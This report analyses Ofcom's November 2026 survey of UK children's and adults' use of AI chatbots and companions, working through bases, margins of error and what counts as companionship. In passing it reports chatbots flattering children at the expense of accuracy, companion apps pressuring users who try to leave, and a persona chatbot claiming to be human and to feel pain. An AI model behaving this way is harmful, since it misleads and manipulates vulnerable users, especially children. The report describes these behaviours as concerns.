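# Ofcom's November 2026 research on children, adults and AI chatbots

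## What Ofcom published on 24 November 2026

On 24 November 2026 Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, published research on how children and adults use AI chatbots. An AI chatbot is a program, such as ChatGPT, that answers its user in natural language. Ofcom found that 81% of children aged 8 to 17 had used one in the previous six months, compared with 64% of adults, and that some people in both groups use chatbots for company. The same morning it released a discussion paper, *Artificial Intimacy: Understanding the emergence of AI companions in the digital age*, about people using chatbots for company and the products that cater to them.

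### Ofcom and the Online Safety Act

Ofcom began as a regulator of competition in telecoms and standards in broadcasting. It now also regulates post, network security, on-demand programmes, radio spectrum and online services. Online services are the newest part of its remit and have changed the organisation a good deal. Sir Ian Cheshire, who became Ofcom's chair in 2026, called it a "multiregulator" before the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee that October, and estimated that online safety had brought in 450 new people (*Oral evidence*, 2026).

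The growth is due to the Online Safety Act 2023, which requires providers of certain online services to assess and reduce the risk of harm to their users, especially children. Ofcom writes the codes of practice on how to comply and can fine companies that do not. In an open letter to providers about chatbots, Ofcom gave examples of the measures in its draft codes: a named person accountable for compliance, a trained and properly resourced moderation team, complaints procedures that people can find and use, and strict age checks on services that allow the most harmful kinds of content.

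These rules cover a chatbot only if it meets one of the Act's definitions of a regulated service or forms part of a service that does, as Ofcom explained in *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025). Ofcom added that any change to its powers was a matter for government and Parliament. It therefore regulates only some of the AI companions it studies.

### A news release, a survey and a discussion paper

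In its news release *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), Ofcom summarised the research as showing that young people are leading the UK's adoption of chatbots and that both children and adults are turning to them for companionship.

Ofcom's release draws on survey data from children and adults. Ofcom surveyed 2,004 children aged 8 to 17 across the UK, and their parents, in August and September 2026, according to *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026), an article by Children of the Digital Age, an online-safety education organisation that writes for Irish families and schools. The adult figures come from 2,081 people in Great Britain, according to a Bengali article by the Bangladeshi news outlet bdnews24.com, *Teenagers Now Rely on AI Chatbots to Make Decisions* (2026; title roughly translated).

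The discussion paper, *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), is a different sort of document from either, and its legal standing is easy to overrate. Ofcom's website lists it under "Research, statistics and data", which Ofcom describes as evidence it gathers to inform its work as a regulator. Rules and guidance appear under "Information for industry", and proposals and decisions under "Consultations and statements". Ofcom uses discussion papers to analyse how a technology works, who uses it and what might go wrong, and sometimes to suggest remedies.

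Ofcom stated these limits a year earlier in *The Era of Answer Engines* (2025), a discussion paper on search tools that write an answer instead of listing web pages. It warned that the paper was not formal guidance and did not require providers to do anything. Ofcom also took no view in the paper on whether any particular product counted as a regulated search service under the Act. A discussion paper on companions is the same kind of publication, and its release created no new duty for companies that run companion apps.

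*Artificial Intimacy* is a later paper in a series on AI and online safety. The first paper on deepfakes, *Deepfake Defences*, sorted these fabricated images, videos and recordings by purpose (to demean, defraud or disinform) and listed a dozen ways of countering them. The second, *The Attribution Toolkit*, covered labels and watermarks that identify content as machine-made. Ofcom's technical staff tested common watermarks and measured how far they could remove them from images. *The Era of Answer Engines* followed in November 2025, and in June 2026 Ofcom still called it its most recent discussion paper on generative AI.

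These papers are not binding, but they can inform documents that are. In *Ofcom's strategic approach to AI, 2026/27*, published on 4 June 2026, Ofcom says its deepfake research directly informed a draft code of practice on fraudulent advertising. It is uncertain whether the research on companions will have a similar influence, partly because that depends on what powers Parliament gives Ofcom.

### What the paper on companions covers

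Ofcom had announced the work in the same June plan. It said it would examine what companions imply for online safety because of the many concerns that they could encourage unhealthy relationships between chatbot and user and create harmful dependencies. It also planned a separate study of trust in chatbots as part of its work on media literacy. The trust study is about language: how people talk about chatbots, how far they treat them as human-like (which Ofcom calls anthropomorphism), and how a chatbot's wording and presentation affect people's trust in it. Ofcom remarked that companies and institutions, as well as users, are prone to anthropomorphism.

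*Artificial Intimacy* covers two broad questions: how people in the UK engage with AI companions, and what this could mean for online safety. Children of the Digital Age gave a more detailed idea of the paper's subject matter in five articles published within two days of its release. The first is about why children use chatbots. *What Happens When AI Always Tells Children They Are Right?* (2026) covers sycophancy, the tendency of a chatbot to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. *Do Children Really Understand That AI Cannot Feel?* (2026) discusses simulated feeling, and *How AI Companions Can Emotionally Manipulate Children* (2026) discusses the pressure that a companion's replies can put on a child who wants to stop talking. The last, *How AI Chatbots Could Shape Children's Beliefs and Behaviour* (2026), is about how chatbots could reinforce harmful ideas.

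The organisation wrote those headings and much of the advice under them, but it attributes some points directly to Ofcom. One is that the risks of companions extend beyond individual harmful messages. A filter that checks each message for forbidden content would miss those wider risks. The organisation also says Ofcom highlighted a Harvard Business School working paper by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, who tested how popular companion apps reply when a user tries to say goodbye.

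The conclusions that can safely be credited to Ofcom are cautious. According to bdnews24.com, it warned that chatbots are becoming common and can create risks. Children of the Digital Age, in its first article, infers from the paper's argument that safety tests should cover long conversations as well as single replies, and that a service should detect when a child keeps coming back for reassurance. Both ideas are reasonable, but neither should be quoted as a recommendation by Ofcom.

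### Chatbots, assistants, companions and characters

Ofcom has used the word "chatbot" in slightly different ways. *The Era of Answer Engines* used it as shorthand for AI search chatbots, with ChatGPT as the example. A month later, Ofcom's explainer on regulation used it more broadly, for a tool that people turn to for work, study, research, entertainment "or simply for conversation". The broader sense is more useful here because a survey about companionship has to include products that weren't built for search.

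A general-purpose assistant is a chatbot built for many tasks. Google's Gemini, for example, can draft a letter, explain a theorem or plan a meal. Some people also use assistants for company, but that is little evidence of what the assistants were designed to do.

An AI companion is a chatbot that a company designs or markets to sustain a personal relationship with its user, or that someone uses in that way. Ofcom has used the term cautiously. In its June plan, it wrote of "so-called 'AI companions'" and described them by the worry they cause, without listing features that distinguish them from other chatbots. A fuller description accompanied a study of young adults by the Autonomy Institute, a British research organisation. According to the summary in Electronic Specifier's *Four in five young people in the UK*, companions are artificial personas that run on large language models (systems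 trained on large amounts of text, which produce a chatbot's replies). They often have human-like avatars, personalities the user can adjust, and long-term memory. The apps exist to simulate a continuing social relationship.

Replika, one of the services that the summary names, fits this easily. The notes to the Autonomy Institute's *Me Myself and AI* (2025) cite a 2024 interview with The Verge in which Replika's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, said that the future of AI might mean friendship and even marriage with chatbots.

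ChatGPT is hard to classify as either an assistant or a companion. Ofcom has treated it as a search tool, and a pupil may open it only for help with a maths problem. Children of the Digital Age gives the invented case of a pupil who finishes the exercise, then asks why a friend has stopped speaking to them, and the conversation drifts into feeling left out. ChatGPT is still an assistant by design, but the pupil has begun to use it partly as a companion. If the pupil returned every evening for similar conversations, it would be hard not to call it one. A count of companion users will therefore be small or large depending on whether researchers classify chatbots by design or by use.

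The Autonomy Institute's headline that "four in five young people" have used a companion is easily confused with Ofcom's eight in ten, but the Institute's figure covers young adults' use of companions, while Ofcom's covers children's use of chatbots of every kind.

An AI character is a chatbot that a company or a user has given a fixed persona, real or fictional. Character.AI offers many of them, including one modelled on Oscar Wilde. In November 2026, Andelka Phillips, a legal scholar at the University of Leicester, asked the Wilde chatbot whether it was human. Phillips reproduces the reply in *The Ticker Tape*. The chatbot stayed in character throughout, saying that it was "quite human", felt pain and joy, and had an insatiable desire for better champagne. A character need not be a companion, since someone might question the Wilde chatbot once, for a school essay or a joke, and never go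 back. But many companions do have a persona, and people who write about the industry often combine the terms. When Ofcom opened an investigation in January 2026 into whether the company Novi was complying with the rules on age checks, SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service* (2026) described the product as an "AI character companion chatbot service".

Standard-setters have encountered the same overlap. In June 2026 the engineering body IEEE published a recommended practice on what it calls emulated empathy. The document's title refers to "partner-based general-purpose" AI systems, combining two categories that a neat classification would separate. Tech Policy Press' *Intimate Functionality* suggests the document as a starting point for British regulators, because their rules are hard to draft and what they are regulating keeps changing.

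### The headline figures

The base for each percentage below, meaning the group of people it is a share of, varies by row. Children could give more than one reason for using a chatbot, so the figures for schoolwork, interests and company overlap.

| Finding | Share | Base | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used an AI chatbot in the previous six months | 81% | UK children aged 8–17 who use the internet | Children of the Digital Age |
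| Used an AI chatbot recently | 64% | Adults in Great Britain | bdnews24.com |
| Use a chatbot daily | 35% | Chatbot users aged 8–17 | bdnews24.com |
| Use a chatbot weekly, daily users included | 82% | Chatbot users aged 8–17 | bdnews24.com |
| Use it to ask questions or follow up interests | 54% | Chatbot users aged 8–17 | bdnews24.com |
| Use it for schoolwork or homework | 53% | Chatbot users aged 8–17 | Children of the Digital Age |
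| Use it for company or someone to talk to | 9% | Chatbot users aged 8–17 | Children of the Digital Age |
| Felt supported by the chatbot they used | 69% | Chatbot users aged 8–17 | Children of the Digital Age |
| Have ever role-played with a chatbot | 35% | Recent chatbot users aged 13–17 | Children of the Digital Age |
| Have talked to an AI character | 12% | Adults in Great Britain (all, or chatbot users only: unclear) | bdnews24.com |
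| Have used a chatbot for mental-health purposes | 8% | Adults in Great Britain (all, or chatbot users only: unclear) | bdnews24.com |
| Felt emotionally connected to the character | Half | British adults who had interacted with an AI character | Children of the Digital Age |

Role-play here means a conversation in which the chatbot, the user or both act a part. *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK*, from the trade publication Telecompaper, gives the age range for the 81% as 11 to 17. This is probably a mistake, because the other two accounts give 8 to 17, and Telecompaper itself uses 8 to 17 for the children who wanted company.

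## What "eight in ten" and "two thirds" measure

In Ofcom's chatbot survey, "use" means any use in the previous six months. A child who asked ChatGPT one question in the spring counts the same as one who talks to it every evening. This is a sensible measure of how widely chatbots have spread, but a poor guide to how much anyone relies on them. Because Ofcom questioned the children in August and September 2026, the six months go back to February or March and include the exam season.

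Ofcom's headline rounds 81% to "eight in ten" and 64% to "two thirds", which makes the gap between children and adults look like 13 percentage points instead of 17.

### Who answered

The 81% excludes any of the 2,004 children who don't use the internet. Nearly all British children aged 8 to 17 go online, so the share of all children would be only slightly lower. bdnews24.com describes chatbot use among the 2,081 adults only as recent. But Ofcom's headline puts the figures for children and adults side by side, which suggests that Ofcom asked both groups about the same six months.

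The children were aged 8 to 17. Children of the Digital Age gives this range beneath its chart of the 81%, while Telecompaper wrongly reports it as 11 to 17. Younger children tend to use chatbots less, so 81% is more surprising if it includes 8-year-olds.

Accounts of the research give the sample sizes but not the company that did the fieldwork, how it recruited people, the exact question or the 81% broken down by age. The chatbot survey probably reached children through their parents, since Ofcom surveyed both and has used this approach in other surveys. In November 2025, for Ofcom's *Understanding children's experiences of using online communities*, a company called Walr emailed adults who had signed up to receive surveys. Eligible parents then handed the device to their child, aged 13 to 17, to answer the relevant questions. In the questionnaire for the Children's Online Safety Tracker,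 Ofcom asks for a parent's consent before the child's.

### How often children use chatbots, and what for

Ofcom's figures for daily use (35%) and weekly use (82%) are shares of children who use chatbots, but they are easily mistaken for shares of all children. Multiplying them by 0.81, the share of online children who use chatbots, converts them to shares of all online children. For daily use, 0.35 × 0.81 = 0.28, so about 28% of online children use a chatbot every day.

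| How often | Share of child chatbot users | Share of all online children aged 8–17 |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | 35% | 28% |
| Weekly but not daily | 47% | 38% |
| Less than weekly | 18% | 15% |
| Not in the previous six months | – | 19% |

About two thirds of online children (66%) therefore use a chatbot at least once a week. *Google survey finds UK teens use AI weekly, still trust parents* (Rojas, 2026) reports a similar figure from Google's survey of more than 6,000 UK teenagers, two thirds of whom used AI tools at least a couple of times a week. The two figures are less comparable than they look, because Google asked about AI tools of all kinds, its respondents were older on average, and "a couple of times a week" is a stricter test than once.

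*What UK Teenagers think in 2026* (Forrest, 2026), a survey for the BBC by the polling company Survation, found that 60% of the 2,087 UK teenagers interviewed currently use generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other material on request. That is 21 points below Ofcom's figure, even though Ofcom's includes 8-year-olds, who would be expected to use chatbots less than teenagers do. The word "currently" may explain most of the difference. A teenager who tried a chatbot once in April is a user by Ofcom's definition, but might well tell Survation that they don't use AI. Leaving out people who use chatbots less than weekly lowers Ofcom's figure from 81% to 66%, which is close to Survation's 60%.

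The two surveys still differ on heavy use. Forrest reports daily or almost daily use by 23% of users, compared with Ofcom's 35% for daily use alone. But the figures for regular use in all three surveys are between 60% and 67%, although their questions differed. For a speaker who means regular use, "about two thirds of children use a chatbot regularly" is a safer statement than "eight in ten use one".

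Among children who use chatbots, the most common purposes were questions or interests (54%) and schoolwork (53%), a difference too small to rank them. These groups make up 44% and 43% of all online children. At least 7% of users gave both reasons, since the two shares of users add up to 107%. Only 9% used a chatbot for company or someone to talk to.

Asking questions is a broad category that could include following the news. Children of the Digital Age cites a Pew Research Center survey which found that about one in five American 13- to 17-year-olds use chatbots for news. Schoolwork is better defined. Survation found that 51% of teenagers had used AI for homework or coursework, compared with Ofcom's 43% of online children. The higher figure is unsurprising because Survation's group was older and was asked about use at any time.

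*Me Myself AI* (2025), by the British online-safety organisation Internet Matters, found that 47% of chatbot users aged 15 to 17 had used one for schoolwork. (The Autonomy Institute's study of young adults has almost the same title.) The comparable Ofcom figure is 53%, because it is also a share of users, but the Internet Matters figure is a year older and covers only the oldest children.

### The margin of error

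A survey of 2,000 people gives an estimate, since a different 2,000 would have answered slightly differently. The size of this sampling error is easy to work out for a simple random sample, in which everyone in the population has the same chance of selection. In about 95% of such samples, the result falls within this distance of the true figure:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share who gave a particular answer and n is the number of people who answered. For the children, 1.96 × √(0.81 × 0.19 / 2,004) = 0.017, or 1.7 percentage points either way. (Strictly, n should be the number of children who use the internet, but the difference is negligible.) For the adults, 1.96 × √(0.64 × 0.36 / 2,081) = 0.021, or 2.1 points.

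Because the two samples are separate, the error on the gap between them is √(1.7² + 2.1²) = 2.7 points. The gap is therefore 17 points, give or take 2.7, or roughly 14 to 20. Chance in the choice of respondents could not plausibly explain a gap that large.

Surveys are rarely simple random samples. Pollsters usually weight the answers, counting some people more than others so that the sample matches the population in age, sex or region. Opinium did this for Nominet's *Safer Internet Day 2026 Report* (2026), a survey of 2,018 UK children aged 8 to 17 that resembles Ofcom's in size and age range. Weighting usually increases the sampling error. If it raised the variance by half, a fairly large increase, the error on Ofcom's gap would grow from 2.7 to 3.3 points, and the gap would still be large by comparison.

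A survey of 2,000 can compare primary-age children with teenagers, but it is too small to show much about how 9-year-olds differ from 10-year-olds. Opinium's sample for Nominet included between 157 and 264 children at each age. With 200 children, a share of 81% has a margin of error of more than 5 points either way, even before weighting.

### Errors that a bigger sample would not fix

The formula accounts only for chance differences between the sample and the population. It assumes that the survey reached the right people and that they understood the question and answered truthfully.

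How a pollster recruits people can greatly affect the results. The research company Savanta reported two surveys that asked parents about a minimum age of at least 16 for social media. In a panel survey, 76% agreed with it, compared with 91% of parents who answered a public consultation. This is an extreme case, because people who seek out a consultation tend to have strong views, and the effect may be smaller for questions about behaviour, such as chatbot use. But online panels are also biased, because their members are comfortable enough online to fill in surveys there, and their children may have readier access to devices than most. If Ofcom used a panel, this probably pushed the 81% up a little.

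A parent in the room could lower the reported figure. The most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13, according to Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), so a 10-year-old may not want to admit to using one. A 15-year-old may be reluctant to say that a chatbot wrote their essay. The effect is probably stronger for sensitive uses than for chatbot use in general.

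The difference between the UK and Great Britain hardly affects the figure, because Great Britain leaves out only Northern Ireland, which has less than 3% of the UK's population. Whether every adult there used a chatbot or none did, the figure for UK adults would be between 62% and 65%.

Whether each figure counts people who are offline could matter more. Ofcom's figure for children leaves out those who don't use the internet, but its figure for adults may include adults who don't. If it does, and one in twenty adults is offline, then 64% of all adults would be about 67% of adults who are online, and the gap would shrink from 17 points to 14. Some of the original gap would reflect access to the internet rather than interest in chatbots.

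It is also uncertain what respondents counted as a chatbot. Ofcom's paper on answer engines distinguishes chatbots such as ChatGPT from AI summaries such as Google's AI Overviews, which put AI-written answers on an ordinary page of search results. Children may not make this distinction, since Ofcom's *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026) reports that many of them did not appear to tell different AI tools apart. Counting the summaries as chatbots would inflate the 81%, while failing to recognise a chatbot inside another app would lower it. The problem is worst for the most common purpose, asking questions, because people also use search engines for that.

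Ofcom's 81% includes children who use either assistants or companions, without separating the two. *Talking to machines* (2026), a study of children aged 10 to 17 by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, separates them by how companies mainly market each product.

Recording what children do on their devices can avoid the problems of faulty memories and loose definitions. For Ofcom's *Children's passive online measurement report 2*, researchers tracked the websites and apps that 701 children aged 8 to 14 used on their phones, tablets and computers. These records can include chatbot visits that a child has forgotten. They would miss use on a friend's phone, and they can't show why the child opened the chatbot. The sample is also too small for detailed comparisons.

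None of these problems looks big enough to reverse the result. False reports alone would erase the gap only if about one in five of the children who said they had used a chatbot were wrong and adults made no similar error. Children probably use chatbots more than adults as a whole, though the size of the lead is less certain than "17 ± 2.7" suggests.

### Children and young adults

Ofcom's statement that young people are leading adoption is accurate if "young people" includes people in their twenties. The accompanying figures compare children with adults of all ages, whose adoption rates vary widely.

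Ofcom's *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026) reports on a much larger sample of 7,533 UK adults, surveyed through online panels and face-to-face interviews between late September and late November 2025. It found that 54% used AI tools such as ChatGPT, Copilot or Gemini, including 79% of those aged 16 to 24 and 74% of those aged 25 to 34. People aged 16 to 34 make up about three in ten UK adults, so the overall figure of 54% implies that about 45% of those aged 35 and over used these tools. The gap between younger and older adults was around 30 points, far more than the 17-point gap between children and adults a year later.

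In research that Ofcom published in May 2026, children were less likely than young adults to use AI. It put AI use at 56% among 8- to 17-year-olds, almost the same as among all adults. The highest figure it gave for any age group of children was 66%, for 16- and 17-year-olds, which was 13 points below the figure for people aged 16 to 24. These two groups overlap because Ofcom's adult survey starts at 16, and the questions put to children and adults may have differed.

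Children may have overtaken young adults since. Finding out would require an age breakdown of the 2,081 adults, and even that might not be decisive. A representative sample of that size would include only about 250 people aged 16 to 24, giving a margin of error of about 5 points either way. If use in that group had stayed at 79%, it would be impossible to distinguish from the children's 81%. But it has probably risen. If it had risen by 10 points, as the figures for all adults did between the two surveys, it would now be 89%. The surveys asked about different things, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that the new figures are weak evidence for comparing children with young adults.

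### Comparisons with earlier years

Ofcom's figure for children was 56% in May 2026 and 81% in November. The earlier figure was for use of AI in general and the later one was for use of a chatbot within a stated period, so they don't show a 25-point rise in six months. The interval between the surveys was also probably closer to nine months. The fuller version of the May report draws on several surveys, and Ofcom says the later wave of its main one took place in November and December 2025.

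The older figures show how misleading such comparisons can be. The Independent's *Young people the biggest users of generative AI, Ofcom study shows* reported Ofcom's late-2023 finding that 79% of online 13- to 17-year-olds used generative AI tools, as did 40% of those aged 7 to 12. Ofcom could therefore have reported "eight in ten" for teenagers three years ago. If there are about as many children at each age, the share for ages 8 to 17 would have been around 60%.

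Yet in Ofcom's 2025 media research only half of online 8- to 17-year-olds said they used AI tools. Graham Turner reported in the technology site Digit that this was an increase on the year before. The apparent fall is much more likely to come from a difference between the surveys than from children giving up AI in large numbers while ChatGPT was spreading.

| When published | Group | What Ofcom counted | Share | Reported by |
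|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | Online, aged 13–17 | Use of generative AI tools | 79% | The Independent |
| Late 2023 | Online, aged 7–12 | Use of generative AI tools | 40% | The Independent |
| 2025 | Online, aged 8–17 | Use of AI tools | Half | Turner |
| 2025 | Adults | Have used AI tools | Three in ten | Turner |
| April 2026 | UK adults aged 16 and over | Use of AI tools | 54% | Ofcom |
| May 2026 | Aged 8–17 | Use of AI | 56% | Ofcom |
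| November 2026 | Online, aged 8–17 | Use of a chatbot in the previous six months | 81% | Children of the Digital Age |
| November 2026 | Adults in Great Britain | Recent use of a chatbot | 64% | bdnews24.com |

The children's figures for 2025 and May 2026 are the most comparable, and they suggest a modest rise from half to 56%. The adult figures for 2025 and April 2026 are less comparable, because Ofcom had changed its methods and described its trends that year as only indicative. The November 2026 figures don't continue either series.

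Ofcom takes more care when it wants results to be comparable. When it introduced new age bands for its media literacy surveys of children in 2024, it also recalculated the 2021 to 2023 results using those bands, according to its technical report. Recalculating wouldn't help here, because people's answers about AI don't show how they would have answered about chatbots.

Asking about chatbots rather than AI should produce a lower figure, other things being equal, because "AI" is the broader term. The figure may have been higher instead because children who had tried a chatbot once or twice said yes when asked about the past six months, but would not have said that they "use AI". Some may also have recognised the word "chatbot" more readily, especially if the question gave examples. Use has almost certainly grown as well.

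The best evidence of growth comes from Survation, which asked teenagers in both 2023 and 2026 whether they had used AI for homework. The share who had rose from 29% to 51%, or 22 points in three years, so Ofcom's rise of 25 points in nine months is hard to accept at face value. Part of Ofcom's increase is probably real and part is a result of the question, but the published figures don't show how large each part is.

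### Younger children in Ireland and the United States

Irish research also points to rapid growth. In *Children's use of AI has 'exploded' in last 12 months, experts warn*, Casey (2026) covered the annual report of the Irish charity CyberSafeKids for the Irish Examiner. According to Children of the Digital Age, the report put chatbot use at 55% among primary pupils (ages 8 to 12) and 76% among secondary pupils (ages 12 to 15).

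In the United States, Common Sense Media surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute, nearly half of the 9- to 12-year-olds and more than a third of the 9-year-olds had used an AI chatbot or companion.

Both results are lower than Ofcom's 81% suggests for British children of that age. Suppose half of Ofcom's sample was aged 8 to 12 and half 13 to 17. Even if every teenager had used a chatbot, 62% of the younger children would need to have used one for the average to reach 81%. If 95% of the teenagers had, the figure for the younger children would be 67%. If the younger children's rate were 55%, as in Ireland, an 81% average would be impossible because 107% of the teenagers would need to be users.

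British children may have taken up chatbots faster, or Ofcom's question may have captured more casual use. Timing could account for some of the difference with Ireland, since CyberSafeKids published its results before Ofcom had finished its fieldwork. Timing is a weaker explanation for the difference with the American result, which came out in October and counted anyone who had ever used a chatbot. If Ofcom's figure covers ages 11 to 17, as Telecompaper reported, most of the discrepancy would disappear. If it covers ages 8 to 17, at least six in ten British children aged 8 to 12 had used a chatbot in the previous six months, although nearly all of them are officially too young for the most popular ones.

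## What counts as companionship

Companionship is harder to count than chatbot use. Ofcom's research covers five things that news coverage tends to treat as one: seeking company, role-play, seeking emotional or mental-health help, feeling supported, and feeling attached. They often overlap, but any of them can happen without the others. A teenager can role-play with a chatbot as a joke, and an adult can grow fond of a chatbot they first used to plan a holiday.

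### Seeking company

Companionship use means opening a chatbot, or continuing a conversation with it, out of a desire for company or someone to talk to. It depends on the person's reason rather than the product, so it can happen on ChatGPT as well as Replika.

Ofcom's figure for companionship is 9% of chatbot users aged 8 to 17. Telecompaper and Children of the Digital Age both report this figure with the same base. Since 81% of online children use chatbots, this is about 7% of all online children (0.09 × 0.81 = 0.073). The UK has roughly 8 million children aged 8 to 17, so this is more than half a million children.

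About 1,600 of the children in the survey used chatbots, and about 145 of them (9%) gave this answer. The margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points, which is small enough for a national figure, but 145 children are too few for a breakdown by year of age.

It is hard to classify a pupil who finishes a maths problem and then asks about a friend who has stopped speaking to them. Wanting homework help or advice is not the same as wanting company. But if the pupil has the advice and keeps typing because it is pleasant to get an answer, the rest of the conversation is companionship use. Ofcom let children give several reasons, so this pupil could have chosen both schoolwork and company. Children of the Digital Age points out, though, that a child who wants advice may not describe the experience as companionship, so the 9% probably misses some children. It may also include a few who were bored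 and wanted to see how the chatbot would reply to nonsense.

Records of conversations would show a child gradually moving from maths questions to friendship with a chatbot, without relying on the child's own description. Children of the Digital Age mentions an earlier study of this kind, in which researchers could see what young people had typed into various apps but not the replies. Even complete records would leave some cases unclear, because a message such as "Are you there?" could come from a lonely child or from one with a slow connection.

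### Role-play

People role-play for many reasons. Ofcom found that 35% of recent chatbot users aged 13 to 17 had role-played with a chatbot at some point. According to bdnews24.com, this included asking the chatbot to behave like a person and make decisions. The outlet's headline, that teenagers now rely on chatbots to make decisions, seems to be based on this finding. If so, it is a misreading, since a teenager who tells a chatbot to play a king and decide whether to go to war isn't relying on it for real decisions.

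Ofcom's 35% covers only teenagers who use chatbots. If teenagers are at least as likely as younger children to use them, between 81% and 100% of online 13- to 17-year-olds are users, and between 28% and 35% of all online 13- to 17-year-olds have role-played. The 35% also includes role-play at any time, while the 81% counts only recent use, so a 17-year-old who last role-played at 14 is in the 35% if they have used a chatbot for anything recently.

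A teenager might write an adventure story with an AI character, adding a scene every evening, in which the teenager plays a smuggler and the AI plays a ship's captain. This is clearly role-play. It is also companionship use if the teenager comes back for the captain rather than the plot, but the teenager may not know which it is. The case is simpler when a pupil asks ChatGPT to play a waiter so that they can practise ordering lunch in French. That is role-play and schoolwork, and it has almost nothing to do with company.

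Many of the teenagers who role-play must be doing it without seeking company. If 9% of teenage users seek company, the same rate as for all child users, then at least 26 of every 35 teenagers who have role-played don't use chatbots for company. Even if the teenage rate were twice as high, this would be true of about half or more. The 35% is therefore a poor measure of companionship, and adding it to the 9% would be worse, because it would count some teenagers twice.

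### Seeking emotional or mental-health help

People seek emotional help from a chatbot when they bring it a personal problem and hope for comfort or advice. Mental-health help is narrower because the problem has to be psychological, such as anxiety or depression. In both cases the person has a problem and might close the chatbot once they have an answer, whereas someone who wants company may have no problem to discuss.

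Ofcom found that 8% of adults had used chatbots for mental health. If that 8% is a share of the 64% of adults who use chatbots, the figure for all adults is about 5%.

*AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support* (Sandle, 2026) reports a lower figure from a survey of adolescents in England, nearly 3% of whom had turned to chatbots for mental-health support. The figure was much higher among marginalised and vulnerable young people, and the research suggested that chatbots were adding to conventional sources of help, not replacing them. It is surprising that a smaller share of adolescents than adults use chatbots for this, since adolescents generally use chatbots more.

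The wording may explain part of the difference. Someone who asks a chatbot about the symptoms of a panic attack might be having one, worrying about a brother or writing an essay. All three reasons could count as "mental-health purposes", but only the first person is clearly looking for support. A teenager who is miserable after a break-up might not count in either survey, because they may see the problem as sadness rather than mental health.

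### Feeling supported

A person feels supported when they judge that a chatbot has helped or encouraged them. According to Children of the Digital Age, 69% of chatbot users aged 8 to 17 felt supported by the chatbot they used. Since 81% of online children use chatbots, that is about 56% of all online children, the largest of Ofcom's figures on anything resembling companionship.

Most of this support has little to do with companionship. Even if every child who used a chatbot for company felt supported by it, they would account for only 9 of the 69 percentage points. The rest, nearly nine in ten of the children who felt supported, did not give company as a reason for using a chatbot. A child may well feel supported after getting a patient explanation of fractions or undeserved praise for a poem.

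Children of the Digital Age also notes that feeling supported does not show that a chatbot gives effective emotional care or improves a child's wellbeing. It would be wrong to say that seven in ten children get emotional support from chatbots, because the 69% is a share of users, not of all children, and the support need not be emotional.

### Feeling attached

Attachment is a bond with the chatbot itself that lasts between conversations, so the person would miss it if it disappeared. Ofcom's nearest figure is that half of the British adults who had interacted with an AI character reported feeling emotionally connected to it, which is a weaker feeling than attachment.

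This kind of connection may last only an evening. People cry when a character in a novel dies and start another novel the next day, and someone could feel close to an AI character in the same way while a story lasts. Conversely, a person who chats to an assistant every day for company, but would happily switch to a cheaper one, seeks company without being attached. The person who felt close to the character would probably count as connected under Ofcom's question, which would not apply to the daily user if the assistant had no persona.

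Half of the adults who have talked to an AI character have felt connected to one, but this group is small, and its size depends on whether the 12% who have talked to a character is a share of all adults in Great Britain or only of chatbot users. If it is a share of all adults, 6% of adults have felt connected to a character. If it is a share of chatbot users, who make up 64% of adults, then 7.7% of adults have talked to a character and just under 4% have felt connected to one. Great Britain has more than 50 million adults, so the difference is between about 3 million people and about 2 million. The choice of base matters more than sampling error, which is no more than about one percentage point for either result.

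The wording in bdnews24.com slightly favours reading the 12% as a share of all adults, because the figure comes straight after the adult sample size and the 64%, with no mention of a narrower group. But the outlet also gives the shares of children who use chatbots for questions and for schoolwork without naming a base, and those are shares of users. The base for the 12% is therefore uncertain, and "4% to 6% of adults" is the safest statement.

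There is no matching figure for children. The adult rate of about half may not apply to the 35% of teenagers who have role-played, because adults who choose to talk to AI characters may differ from these teenagers, and role-play can happen without an AI character, as in the French waiter example. Halving the 35% to estimate that about one in six teenage users feels connected to a chatbot would therefore be unreliable. Children of the Digital Age rightly concludes that these figures cannot show how many children become emotionally attached.

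### How wording and time frame change the result

Surveys on related questions have produced figures from 3% to 80%. One of the most widely reported is by the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests advanced AI systems. It surveyed a representative sample of 2,028 people in the UK, according to Briefly's *Third of UK citizens have used AI for emotional support, research reveals*. Internet Matters studied children for its July 2025 report, and the Autonomy Institute studied people aged 18 to 24 for its December 2025 report. In Australia, eSafety surveyed 1,950 children aged 10 to 17 in February and March 2026.

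| What counted | Group | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interacting with an AI companion | UK, aged 18–24 | Four in five | Autonomy Institute |
| Using one for emotional advice or therapeutic support | UK, aged 18–24 (all, or companion users only: unclear) | Two in five | Autonomy Institute |
| Saying that a chatbot is like talking to a friend | Child chatbot users classed as vulnerable | 50% | Internet Matters |
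| Saying that a chatbot is like talking to a friend | All child chatbot users | 35% | Internet Matters |
| Using AI for emotional support, companionship or social interaction | UK participants | A third | Briefly |
| The same, weekly | UK participants | Nearly one in ten | Briefly |
| The same, daily | UK participants | 4% | Briefly |
| Seeking advice from a chatbot | Child chatbot users | 23% | Internet Matters |
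| Having no one else to speak to | Child chatbot users | 12% | Internet Matters |
| Using a chatbot for company or someone to talk to | UK chatbot users aged 8–17 | 9% | Children of the Digital Age |
| Using an AI companion | Australia, aged 10–17 | 8% | eSafety |
| Using a chatbot for mental-health purposes | Adults in Great Britain (all, or chatbot users only: unclear) | 8% | bdnews24.com |
| Using a chatbot for mental-health support | Adolescents in England | Nearly 3% | Sandle |

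The AI Security Institute's results show the effect of the time frame most clearly, because they cover the same people and the same category of use. A third of people had used AI for these purposes, but only about an eighth of that group did so daily, and around seven in ten did so less than once a week. Techworld BD's *One in three use AI for emotional support* (2025) suggests in its headline that the whole group does this regularly, which isn't true of most of them.

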